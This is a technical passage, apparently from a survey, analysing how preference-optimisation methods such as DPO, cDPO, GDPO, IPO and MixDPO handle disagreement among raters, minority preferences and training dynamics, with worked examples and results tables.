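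### A minority that is not mistaken

In the original mortgage pair, both answers are correct, and three of the ten raters prefer the one with the repayment schedule. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, rDPO treats the pair as if all ten had chosen the short answer. Collecting more votes doesn't help, because a more precise estimate of the 70% leads to the same correction. GDPO also trains the model to favour the short answer, but less strongly.

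Datasets with one vote per pair are worse for raters in the minority. If the only rater is someone who wants the schedule, and the policy has learned from other pairs to prefer short answers, the recorded label looks like an error. ROPO may discard the pair, and PLC-DPO may reverse it, turning a minority's vote into one for the majority. Liang and colleagues are aware of this risk and keep some of the DPO loss partly because its softer probabilities might help avoid discrimination against minorities.

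Flips are not random here, as this approach assumes. A slip is unrelated to who made it, but people who like worked examples tend to like them on many prompts. Such lasting differences between groups can't be seen in a dataset that drops the raters' identities. A developer who keeps the identities could show the same people some of the same pairs again. Careless votes would often change, while preferences and sincere misconceptions would mostly stay the same. To find the misconceptions, someone still has to check the arithmetic in the repayment schedule.

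## Modelling people or groups separately

A vote share doesn't show how much the choice matters to each person, or whether the same people are outvoted on every prompt. Several methods are meant to model both.

### Indifference and division

Two pairs can have the same soft label of 0.5 for different reasons. In one, nobody cares which answer they get, so each rater picks at random. In the other, half the raters strongly want the short answer and half strongly want the repayment schedule. If the two groups' reward gaps are +4 and −4, the Bradley-Terry model implies that each rater votes for their favourite 98% of the time.

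GDPO gets no training signal from either pair, and cDPO pulls both margins back to zero. Under GDPO, which of the divided raters the policy favours therefore depends on the reference model and on what the policy learns from other pairs. A second vote from each rater would distinguish the two cases, because the indifferent raters would repeat their first choice half the time and the divided ones about 96% of the time.

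Strength of preference can also make the less popular response in a pair the better one on average. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of customers lose 1 unit of utility from reading about it and 20% gain 10, mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 units on average. But the label is 0.8 against mentioning it, so GDPO trains the model to leave it out.

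### A lasting 70/30 split

Now suppose the split over mortgages holds on every prompt, with the same 70% of people preferring short explanations and the same 30% preferring worked examples. GDPO keeps moving towards the short answers, because its loss has no minimum at a finite margin. cDPO stops at a margin of 0.847, but at $\beta = 0.1$ that margin multiplies the reference model's odds of the short answer by $(7/3)^{10}$, the same factor of about 4,800 as before. If the reference model wrote the two answers equally often, the fitted policy would write the long one about once in 4,800 tries, far less than 30% of the time. Even if the reference model favoured the long answer ten to one, the fitted policy would favour the short one by about 480 to 1.

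To answer in 70/30 proportions from an even start, the policy would need a margin of only $0.1 \times 0.847 \approx 0.085$, which gives an implied preference probability of 0.52. Fitting the preference share is the same as answering in proportion to it when $\beta = 1$ and the reference odds are even, but not in general. Furuta and colleagues used greedy decoding in their evaluations, which gives the same answer to a prompt every time, so their outputs would not show such a split.

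It isn't obvious, though, that a model should answer in proportion to users' preferences. If it randomly writes the short mortgage answer 70% of the time and the other style 30% of the time, a random user gets their preferred style with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. Always writing the short answer satisfies 70% of users, but the other 30% never get the style they prefer.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates three easily confused goals. Under Overton pluralism, one answer covers the range of reasonable views. Under steerable pluralism, the model adopts the perspective someone asks for. Under distributional pluralism, the model's answers, taken together, vary as a population's do. For the mortgage prompt, a short definition followed by an offer of a worked schedule would largely meet the Overton goal. Matching a distribution makes more sense when the outputs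 stand in for a population, as in a simulated survey, but developers then also have to say which population they mean.

### What a single reward averages

Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what happens when one reward function has to fit votes from people who differ. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the votes but isn't an input to the reward model, such as a rater's identity.

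Take a finite set of answers, and let $p(a,b)$ be the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. Fit a reward $\hat u$ to these shares with the usual cross-entropy loss, with every pair equally common. Apart from a small regularising term, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\sum_b p(a,b) = \sum_b \sigma\big(\hat u(a) - \hat u(b)\big).$$

The right-hand side increases with $\hat u(a)$, so answers with a larger left-hand side get a higher reward. Dividing the left-hand side by the number of answers gives the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average chance that a rater prefers it to another answer. cDPO on accurate vote shares and DPO on single votes minimise this loss, so they also rank answers by Borda count. DPO on majority labels replaces every share with 0 or 1, so it ranks answers by how many pairwise majorities they win. The theorem doesn't cover GDPO, which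 has a different loss.

Borda count gives the same ranking as average reward if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer. When groups want different things, the two can diverge. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally common types of rater and summaries of three lengths:

| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
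|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

If each type's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, about 50.3% of raters prefer the medium summary to the short one, and the same share prefer it to the long one. The medium summary therefore has the highest Borda count, although it has the lowest average reward. DPO on majority labels would push the policy towards it on both pairs. GDPO would multiply both margins by about 0.006, so the policy would barely change. This avoids most of the push towards the medium summary, but GDPO would also learn almost nothing from the strong preferences of types A and B.

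Borda count also depends on which answers are in the dataset. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising the share of a third answer from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data. They found similar behaviour in a real survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. When they estimated rewards for groups with different political leanings, an option that was only the second or third choice of each group came first under Borda count. Moderately changing how often each option appeared changed the winner.

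Shirali and colleagues want a single policy to maximise the average reward across types. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can't identify that average, however much data there is. In the Pell Grant example, if people always vote for what they prefer, the votes are the same whether low-income students gain 10 units or 1, but the average changes sign. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that Borda count's tendency to underweight extreme preferences has an upside, since catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

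### Distributional preference learning

Distributional preference learning (DPL) gives each answer a distribution of rewards instead of a single number. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean $\mu(a)$ and a standard deviation $s(a)$ for each answer. It treats the rewards of two answers as independent draws from normal distributions, so the loss when a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right),$$

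where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The denominator acts like GDPO's temperature for each pair, except that it comes from the two answers and not from the vote on them. A categorical version learns probabilities for a fixed set of reward values.

A single label of 0.5 still can't distinguish indifferent raters from divided ones, because equal means fit it for any $s$. Comparisons with other answers can help. Suppose both mortgage answers have a mean of 0, and a poor third answer has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the mortgage answers also have $s = 0.5$, about 99.8% of raters should prefer either of them to the poor one. If they have $s = 3$, only 74% should. This calculation assumes that the answers' scores are independent, which is a weakness because people who love short answers may well dislike long ones.

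Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on Anthropic's conversation data. Some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, and the reward model wasn't told which instruction applied. To measure the effect of hidden context, the researchers calculated $r^2$, the share of the variation in reward that the answers themselves account for:

| Training data | $r^2$, mean and variance | $r^2$, categorical |
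|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The drop in the last row measures the disagreement caused by giving raters different instructions. The remaining variation within each dataset could come from taste, carelessness or different readings of the same instruction, and $r^2$ doesn't separate these. The two versions also give quite different values for the same data, so only comparisons within a column mean much.

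The learned spread can help avoid harmful answers. For a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into answering harmfully), the researchers checked whether each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on both datasets did so 25.1% of the time. Categorical DPL did so 32.1% of the time when they used its average reward, but only 13.4% when they used the first percentile of each distribution, and its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons stayed at 66.2%. This tested the reward models, not text from a policy trained on them.

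### Two criteria in one model

Furuta and colleagues used the same two kinds of data to see how a scalar soft label copes with conflicting preferences. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, they trained one model on the helpfulness and harmlessness datasets together. Its win rates against PaLM 2-L, in percent, were:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
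| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.80 | 60.22 |
| DPO | 71.57 | 70.26 |
| cDPO | 72.73 | 72.37 |
| GDPO | 74.07 | 73.73 |

GDPO came first on both criteria. It led cDPO by about 22 test prompts on each dataset, with one training run per method. The researchers suggest that soft labels ease the conflict between the criteria, but their separate training runs only partly support this. Compared with training on helpfulness alone, joint training lowered the helpfulness win rate by 14.6 points for DPO and 14.8 for GDPO. On harmlessness, the drop was 5.1 points for DPO and 4.0 for GDPO. The jointly trained starting model was also weaker, so the conflict isn't the only possible reason for these drops.

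The experiment also provides little evidence about groups of people, even though DPL's mathematics treats both criteria and raters as hidden context. Each training pair had a label for only one criterion. A soft label for helpfulness records any uncertainty in the judge model about which of two answers is more helpful. It doesn't record conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, so the agreement factor never measures that conflict.

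More importantly, one policy can often satisfy both criteria by answering different prompts differently. It can refuse to explain embezzlement and give a detailed answer about tipping a taxi driver, and the same user may approve of both. But the prompt "Explain what a mortgage is" doesn't show whether the user wants the schedule. DPL's cautious scoring likewise makes sense for harm, where a low score on one criterion can be reason enough to avoid an answer. Applied to differences between people, it could favour the medium summary that nobody much wants.

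### Varying the strength of preferences

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, model differences in how strongly people prefer one answer to another. In the Bradley-Terry reading of DPO, β sets how sharply choices respond to a difference in reward. MixDPO draws it from a distribution and averages the predicted probability over the draws:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MixDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim p(\beta)}\big[\sigma(\beta\,\Delta)\big]\Big],$$

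where $\Delta$ is again the bare difference between the two answers' log-ratios. The distribution is either log-normal, which requires 16 random draws per update, or gamma, for which the average has a closed form. Training learns its parameters together with the policy. The idea comes from mixed logit models, which economists use to study choices such as how people travel to work.

The effect is easiest to see with only two possible values of β, 0.02 and 0.18, which average 0.1. When $\Delta = 0$, MixDPO's push on the log-ratios is 0.05, the same as DPO's with $\beta = 0.1$. When the policy ranks a pair against the label, with $\Delta = -20$, DPO's push is 0.088 and MixDPO's is 0.022. MixDPO's push is smaller because its mixture allows for the surprising label to come from a weak preference, represented by the smaller β.

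This discounting helps if the vote is a mistake. But MixDPO would also discount a sincere vote from a minority, which will often contradict what the policy has learned from everyone else. Every draw of β is positive, so all the imagined raters rank the two answers in the same order and differ only in how consistently they choose the one they rank higher. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model disagreement about the strength of preferences, not about what makes an answer good.

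They compared MixDPO with DPO on three datasets. Two of them, PRISM and Community Alignment, have varied raters and prompts about values, and the third is Anthropic's helpful and harmless data (HH). GPT-4-Turbo compared each trained model's answers with those of its fine-tuned starting model. The win rates, in percent, were:

| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
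| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| HH, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| HH, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

The log-normal version scored at least as high as DPO in every comparison and took only 2% longer to train. The gamma version gained the most on PRISM but lost 11 and 17 points on HH, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that MixDPO doesn't sacrifice aggregate performance. The learned variance of β fell quickly on HH and stayed higher on the other two datasets. This fits the idea that raters in those two datasets differ more, though more varied prompts could have the same effect.

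Imai and colleagues also report that MixDPO raised the average preference margin for demographic subgroups on PRISM. This margin, the difference in log-likelihood between the preferred and rejected answers, can grow simply because the policy has moved further from the reference model. A subgroup's average can also rise because of pairs on which everyone agrees. Showing that MixDPO protects minorities would require examining the pairs on which the groups disagree.

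### Separate rewards for each group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, model groups directly. They write the population's preference share as a weighted sum, $p^* = \sum_u \eta(u)\,p_u^*$, where $\eta(u)$ is the size of group $u$ and $p_u^*$ is the share of that group who prefer the first answer. An expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between estimating group membership and refitting a reward model for each group, recovers the separate rewards. The policy then maximises the reward of whichever group is worst off:

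$$\max_\pi \min_u\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

In the mortgage example, suppose each group gets a reward of 1 from its favoured style and 0 from the other, and the reference model writes both styles equally often. The max-min policy then writes each style half the time. It would do the same if the minority were 1% of the population, which can be seen as the rule's attraction or as the main objection to it. A policy that maximises the average reward instead, at $\beta = 0.1$, favours the short answer by a factor of $e^{4}$, or about 55 to 1.

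Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much worse a group does under a policy trained on a single reward fitted to everybody than under a policy made for that group. The bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population shrinks. In a test with film reviews, the majority cared about positive sentiment and the minority about brevity, and the single-reward model wrote positive reviews but didn't keep them short. They call the bound an impossibility result, but when the groups' ideal policies differ, any single policy will be less than ideal for at least one group. The bound therefore doesn't show that max-min is the right compromise.

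Shirali and colleagues object to max-min because adding a constant to all of one group's rewards can change which group counts as worst off without changing any of that group's votes. In their summary example, ignoring the KL penalty, max-min always picks the medium summary because type C gets nothing from the short and long ones. If 2 is added to each of type C's rewards, max-min instead picks the short and long summaries half the time each. They prove that, under weak assumptions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards (plus a constant) avoid this problem. A defender of max-min would need a way to compare welfare across people that doesn't rely on the votes.

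Learning the average reward directly, without separate reward models, turns out to be wasteful. If one person of each type votes on the same pair, and $\Delta_u$ is type $u$'s reward gap, the Bradley-Terry model gives

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose } y_1)}{P(\text{all choose } y_2)} = \prod_u e^{\Delta_u} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}.$$

So the log odds among unanimous votes equal the sum of the reward gaps, which is the average gap times the number of types. With two types whose gaps are +1 and −3, only 29% of votes are unanimous, but 88% of those favour $y_2$. That gives log odds of about −2, and dividing by the two types gives the correct average gap of −1. Shirali and colleagues propose a loss that uses only unanimous votes, and prove that no loss of this direct kind can use the other votes and still guarantee finding the best policy. They also propose an approximate correction to DPO that needs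 only two comparisons from the same rater.

A different approach is to let the policy write for several groups. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, do this with a method called Group Distributional Preference Optimization, which is unrelated to geometric DPO despite having the same initials. The model first writes a token for a "belief", such as how far it agrees with a statement, and then an answer that fits:

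$$p_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_b p_\theta(b\mid x)\,p_\theta(y\mid x,b).$$

One part of the loss matches the probabilities of the belief tokens to the group's actual distribution. The other is a DPO loss that compares answers conditioned on a belief. For mortgages, the model could choose "wants a definition" 70% of the time and "wants the arithmetic" 30%, and learn to write a good answer for each. The proportions no longer depend on β, so the factor of 4,800 doesn't arise.

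Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B on synthetic conversations about global issues, using survey answers from the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. Under DPO, the margins for the least common opinions stayed negative and became more so during training, and the model's distribution of opinions moved further from the real one. Their method narrowed that gap. It requires knowing the belief behind each answer, which is straightforward for survey questions and film ratings but not for most chatbot requests.

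### The case for one policy

Without further assumptions, a developer can recover groups of raters that persist across pairs only if the same raters judge many pairs and the dataset records which rater made each judgment. Each group also needs enough votes for a reliable estimate. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) presents a method for inferring population shares from pairwise comparisons without group labels, but describes the problem as ill-conditioned because the comparisons don't determine a unique answer.

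Even perfect knowledge of every group's preferences doesn't determine what a shared model should write. Shirali and colleagues defend a single policy for cases where the system can't tell which type of user it is serving, and where truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Someone must then choose whether to maximise the average reward, prioritise the worst-off group or follow some other rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) asks what it means to align a model to "the people" when their preferences differ. GDPO's implicit answer is to follow the majority on each pair, with an initial push proportional to the majority's lead.

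This reply is strongest when the model must answer knowing nothing about the user. It is weaker for a chatbot that can offer a repayment schedule or remember that the user has asked for one before. In that case, a separate reward model for each group would be useful even if the developer never decides how to combine them.

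## Where training ends under each objective

The GDPO loss has no minimum for any label above 0.5, so how far GDPO moves the policy towards the majority's answer depends on when the developer stops training. The stopping time also determines whether contested pairs end up with smaller margins than clear ones.

### The lowest point of each loss

If training continued forever on a single pair and nothing else affected its margin, the margin would settle where the derivative of each loss is zero. The numbers for the IPO family use $\beta = 1$ and the loss as given in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*.

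| Loss | Final margin $h$ | $\hat p = 0.55$ | $\hat p = 0.7$ | $\hat p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the majority label | none | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded |
| GDPO | none | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded |
| cDPO | $\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$ | 0.20 | 0.85 | 2.94 |
| IPO and GIPO | $\frac{1}{2\beta}$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| cIPO | $\frac{2\hat p-1}{2\beta}$ | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

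ROPO and GROPO behave like DPO here, because both of their terms keep falling as the margin widens.

Only cDPO and cIPO have endpoints that depend on how many raters agreed. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) gives the general rule for losses on individual votes. If a share $\eta$ of votes favours the first answer, the average logistic loss is lowest at the log odds of $\eta$, and the average squared loss is lowest at $2\eta - 1$. The endpoints of cDPO and cIPO follow this rule, apart from cIPO's factor of $1/(2\beta)$. The rule doesn't apply to GDPO, because $\hat p$ is inside the logistic function and the loss is therefore not an average over votes.

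With the loss printed in Furuta and colleagues' paper and the values of β they used on Plasma Plan, the final log-ratio difference is 50 for IPO and 200 for GIPO. Both endpoints are finite, but GIPO would reach its endpoint only when the trained model's odds were $e^{200}$ times the reference model's, and training may well stop long before that.

The unbounded entries also assume that the policy can widen every favoured margin at once. Azar and colleagues tested this with three possible answers, one comparison per pair and a consistent ranking. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put almost all the probability on the top answer, however large the KL coefficient was. GDPO would have done the same, since each pair had only one vote. IPO stayed near the reference model when the coefficient was large. If the three comparisons had instead formed a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), the margins would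 have had to sum to zero, and DPO's loss would have been lowest with all three at zero. Large models can probably satisfy most of their training pairs together, so the unbounded case seems closer to practice.

### The path of GDPO's margins

With no endpoint to compare, what matters is how quickly each margin grows. The calculation below is an idealisation and doesn't come from Furuta and colleagues. It treats each pair's margin as a separate parameter and takes infinitely small gradient steps. Write $c = 2\hat p - 1$ for the agreement factor. Gradient descent on the GDPO loss then gives

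$$\frac{dh}{dt} = c\,\sigma(-c h),$$

where $t$ is training time, in units that absorb the learning rate. Let $u = ch$ be the scaled margin. Its speed is $c$ times that of $h$:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \frac{c^2}{1+e^u}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $1 + e^u$ and integrating from $u = 0$ at $t = 0$ gives

$$u + e^u = (2\hat p - 1)^2\, t + 1.$$

Solving this numerically and dividing $u$ by $c$ gives the margins:

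| Label $\hat p$ | $t = 1$ | $t = 10$ | $t = 100$ | $t = 1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 4.43 | 21.8 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 6.66 | 12.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.41 | 2.18 | 4.84 | 7.4 |
| 1.00 (same as DPO) | 0.44 | 2.18 | 4.57 | 6.9 |

At $t = 1$, the margins are in the intended order and almost proportional to agreement. At $t = 10$, the pair labeled 0.95 still has a much larger margin than the pair labeled 0.55 (2.2 against 0.5). The 7-to-3 pair overtakes the 0.95 pair at about $t = 24$, and the 0.55 pair overtakes it at about $t = 115$, when both margins are close to 5. By $t = 1000$, the order has completely reversed, and the most contested pair has a margin about three times that of the unanimous one.

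The scaled margin $u$ eventually grows like $\log(c^2 t)$, so the margin grows like $\log(c^2 t)/c$. A small $c$ barely changes the logarithm, but dividing by it makes the margin much larger. At $t = 1000$, the 0.55 pair has a scaled margin of only 2.18, the same as a unanimous pair at $t = 10$. Since the loss depends only on the scaled margin, training continues to increase the pair's margin.

DPO trained on majority labels follows the bottom row for every pair, however the vote split. At the same β, GDPO therefore has smaller margins than DPO on contested pairs early in training and larger margins later.

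The versions with a squared loss don't have this problem. For GIPO, the same idealisation gives

$$h(t) = \frac{1}{2\beta}\left(1 - e^{-2(2\hat p-1)^2 t}\right).$$

All pairs approach the same target from below, and pairs with more agreement are always closer to it. At $t = 10$, a pair with a label of 0.55 has covered 18% of the distance, and a pair with a label of 0.7 has covered 96%. Under cIPO, every pair moves towards its own target at the same relative speed, so the pairs also stay in the intended order.

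A similar reversal appears in older work on classification. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) proves that linear classifiers trained past zero training error need multipliers inside the logistic loss to give rare classes larger margins, and that adding constants doesn't work. It also finds that the same multipliers can harm the rare classes at the start of training. GDPO has the opposite problem, since it is meant to produce the early effect but would produce the late one if trained for long enough. The linear classifiers share their parameters across examples, so the reversal probably isn't just a result of treating pairs as independent.

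Training a language model is much messier than this calculation, because an update on one pair changes the margins of thousands of others. If contested and clear pairs reward the same features, such as brevity, their margins will tend to move together, and the reversal may be weaker or come later. Adaptive optimisers, which rescale gradients, also change the timing. Most developers also stop training early, which Agarwal and colleagues treat as a constraint in its own right. With plain gradient descent, stopping early amounts to limiting how far the parameters can move from their starting values. The policy a developer keeps is then an intermediate point in training and may be far from the loss's minimum.

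### Measured gaps and the choice of checkpoint

Furuta and colleagues tracked the log-ratios of preferred and rejected answers, and the estimated reward gap between them, during training on Plasma Plan and Anthropic Harmless. DPO pushed both log-ratios down sharply while widening the gap. cDPO pushed them down less. The gap grew less under GDPO than under DPO. These trends were the same on both datasets, even though their labels are distributed differently.

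They interpret this as GDPO reducing over-optimisation, which they attribute to the DPO loss pushing the reward gap towards infinity. But GDPO's loss also pushes the gap towards infinity for every label above 0.5. Any reduction they observed must therefore come from slower growth over the period they measured, which doesn't show that the gap would have levelled off.

The different values of β complicate this further. In the idealised calculation, the margin's speed is proportional to $\beta^2$, so GDPO with $\beta = 0.3$ runs through its path nine times as fast as DPO with $\beta = 0.1$. When DPO has reached $t = 10$, GDPO is at $t = 90$:

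| | Margin $h$ | Log-ratio difference $h/\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, any label | 2.2 | 21.8 |
| GDPO, $\hat p = 0.55$ | 4.0 | 13.4 |
| GDPO, $\hat p = 0.7$ | 6.4 | 21.3 |
| GDPO, $\hat p = 0.95$ | 4.7 | 15.7 |

The calculation predicts that GDPO has the smaller log-ratio differences but the larger margins. Furuta and colleagues include β in their definition of the estimated reward gap, which makes it the margin, yet they found a smaller gap for GDPO. If they plotted the log-ratio difference without β, their result would agree with the calculation. Otherwise, effects that the calculation leaves out, such as shared parameters, must be large enough to reverse the predicted order.

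Agarwal and colleagues measured how large these log-ratio differences can become in a longer run, training a 770-million-parameter T5 model on the TL;DR summarisation data. Over the last batch, the average difference for DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ was 73, which gives a margin of 7.3 and an implied preference probability of 99.9%. This corresponds to about $t = 1500$ on the idealised clock, well after GDPO's order reverses. The average for IPO was 4.7, although at the reported $\beta = 0.5$ its squared loss is lowest for each recorded preference at a difference of 2. A shared model therefore doesn't necessarily match the target exactly, even when the loss has a finite one.

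A Gemini model acting as judge rated the DPO model's summaries best after about 2,000 steps and much worse after that. The IPO model improved about as quickly at first and then stayed stable. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that DPO's collapse came from the falling likelihoods of both the preferred and the rejected answers. Furuta and colleagues are less concerned about falling likelihoods, arguing that in open-ended writing, unlike mathematics or code, a model has to make both recorded answers less likely in order to find better ones. That is possible, but the log-ratios can't show whether the probability moved to better or worse answers.

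In the GDPO experiments, the rule for choosing checkpoints limited how much behaviour late in training could affect the results. Furuta and colleagues saved the model every 200 steps and tracked the length of its answers to validation prompts. Once answers began to exceed the maximum length, they took the last four checkpoints before that point. If this never happened, they used a preset maximum number of steps. An AI judge then compared answers from these four checkpoints with answers from PaLM 2-L, and they kept the best checkpoint. Runaway length is a sensible warning sign, but each method could stop at a different time. The published results therefore compare each method's best usable checkpoint and provide little evidence about what would happen if training continued.

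### The bound on GDPO's optimality gap

In the appendix to their paper, Furuta and colleagues argue theoretically that GDPO should end closer to the best policy than DPO does. They extend a theorem from *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), which studies when offline methods such as DPO can find the best policy. The optimality gap of a policy $\pi$ is $J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)$, where $J$ is the RLHF objective with the true reward and $\pi^*$ is the policy that maximises $J$.

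The theorem needs two conditions. The coverage assumption is that no policy under consideration makes any answer more than $C$ times as likely as the reference model does:

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C.$$

The other condition is that the mean squared error of DPO's implied reward is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{dpo}}$ on answers from the reference model. The optimality gap is then at most of order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{dpo}}}$. The factor $C$ appears because the proof uses the error on answers from $\pi^*$ and from the trained policy, while the assumption bounds it only on answers from the reference model.

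For whole answers, $C$ can be enormous. If the reference model gives the short mortgage answer a log-likelihood of −150, a policy that always writes it requires $C = e^{150}$. The bound is informative only for policies that stay close to the reference model.

To get from DPO to GDPO, Furuta and colleagues add two more assumptions. Let $\Delta r^*$ be the true reward gap for a pair, and let $\Delta_{\text{DPO}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{GDPO}}$ be the gaps that the two methods learn. They assume that DPO overestimates the gap by enough that

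$$\Delta r^* \le p^*\,\Delta_{\text{DPO}},$$

and that GDPO learns a proportionally smaller gap,

$$\Delta_{\text{GDPO}} = (2p^*-1)\,\Delta_{\text{DPO}}.$$

Subtracting DPO's squared error on a pair from GDPO's then gives

$$4(1-p^*)\,\Delta_{\text{DPO}}\big(\Delta r^* - p^*\Delta_{\text{DPO}}\big),$$

which the overestimation assumption makes zero or negative. Averaged over pairs, GDPO's error is lower by some amount $\varepsilon_{\bar p} \ge 0$, and its optimality gap is at most of order

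$$C\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{dpo}} - \varepsilon_{\bar p}}.$$

The algebra is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumptions. The midpoint between DPO's gap and GDPO's is exactly $p^*\Delta_{\text{DPO}}$. If the true gap lies below that midpoint, it is closer to GDPO's. So if GDPO multiplies DPO's gap by $2p^*-1$, the overestimation assumption amounts to assuming that GDPO is at least as accurate on every pair. For the mortgage pair, the true gap is 0.85. If DPO has learned a gap of 2, GDPO's is 0.8 and much more accurate. If DPO has learned a gap of 1, GDPO's is 0.4 and less accurate. GDPO is more accurate only when DPO's gap is above $0.85/0.7 = 1.21$.

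The proportional shrinkage is true at the start of training. In the idealised case with equal β, both margins begin by growing in a straight line, GDPO's at $2\hat p - 1$ times DPO's speed. After that, the ratio drifts upwards:

| Label | Assumed ratio | $t = 1$ | $t = 10$ | $t = 1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 3.2 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.1 |

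In the long run it approaches $1/(2\hat p-1)$, the reciprocal of the assumed value. GDPO would then exaggerate the gap more than DPO does and have a larger reward error.

The two assumptions also conflict somewhat, because DPO can overestimate a reward gap only after its margin has grown, while the shrinkage is accurate only while margins are small. If the label equals $p^*$, DPO satisfies the overestimation assumption from about $t = 0.8$ for a label of 0.55, when the ratio is still 0.11. The mortgage pair doesn't satisfy it until $t = 3.6$, when the ratio is 0.55 instead of 0.40. A pair with a label of 0.95 doesn't satisfy it until $t = 24$, by which time GDPO's margin is slightly larger than DPO's. The argument is therefore most plausible for contested pairs fairly early in training. It also doesn't describe the main experiments, where on most datasets GDPO uses a larger β, which breaks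 the assumed ratio from the first step.

Even if every assumption held, a lower upper bound wouldn't prove that GDPO's policy is better. Both policies could sit anywhere below their bounds.

### When the policy cannot fit every margin

So far, each pair has been free to reach its own margin. A real policy has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so it can't represent every reward function. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study what happens then. They assume unlimited data from raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model, with each vote recorded separately, so their DPO loss is the same as cDPO with perfectly accurate labels. They prove that its minimum is a compromise. Among the reward functions that the policy can represent, training picks the one with the lowest

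$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} n_{\text{pair}}\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(p^*_{\text{pair}} \,\|\, p_{\text{pair}}\big),$$

where $n_{\text{pair}}$ counts how often raters compared that pair, and $p_{\text{pair}}$ is the policy's implied preference probability. If the policy can represent the true reward, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. If it can't, the counts decide which pairs it fits well.

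Their example has three answers, A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference model writes each a third of the time. The policy has a single parameter, which forces B's margin over C to be $-m$ when A's is $m$. The true reward gaps over C are 1 for A and 2 for B, so no value of $m$ fits both. When nearly all comparisons are between A and C, training makes $m$ positive because A beats C. This makes B less likely, although B is the best answer, and the policy's average reward falls below the reference model's.

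Global coverage holds in this example, since no policy can make any answer more than three times as likely as the reference model does, but the problem still arises. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage isn't sufficient for DPO to find the best policy, whereas *The Importance of Online Data* calls it both necessary and sufficient. The example doesn't contradict the theorem that Furuta and colleagues quote, because the theorem also requires a small reward error. This policy can't achieve that, and coverage guarantees much less without it.

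Agreement factors matter in this setting because they change how much each pair counts. Suppose the data contain 100 comparisons of A with C, 70 of B with C and none of A with B, and each label is the true preference probability. The first kind has a label of 0.73 and an agreement factor of 0.46, and the second has 0.88 and 0.76. Solving for the best $m$ gives:

| Loss | $m$ at the minimum | Answer the policy favours |
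|---|---|---|
| DPO on majority labels | 0.36 | A |
| cDPO | −0.08 | B |
| GDPO | −0.23 | B |

Majority labels give both kinds of comparison equal weight, so the more common kind determines the outcome. cDPO and GDPO give more weight to the clearer preference, which here also involves the best answer. GDPO has a finite minimum in this case because the pairs push $m$ in opposite directions.

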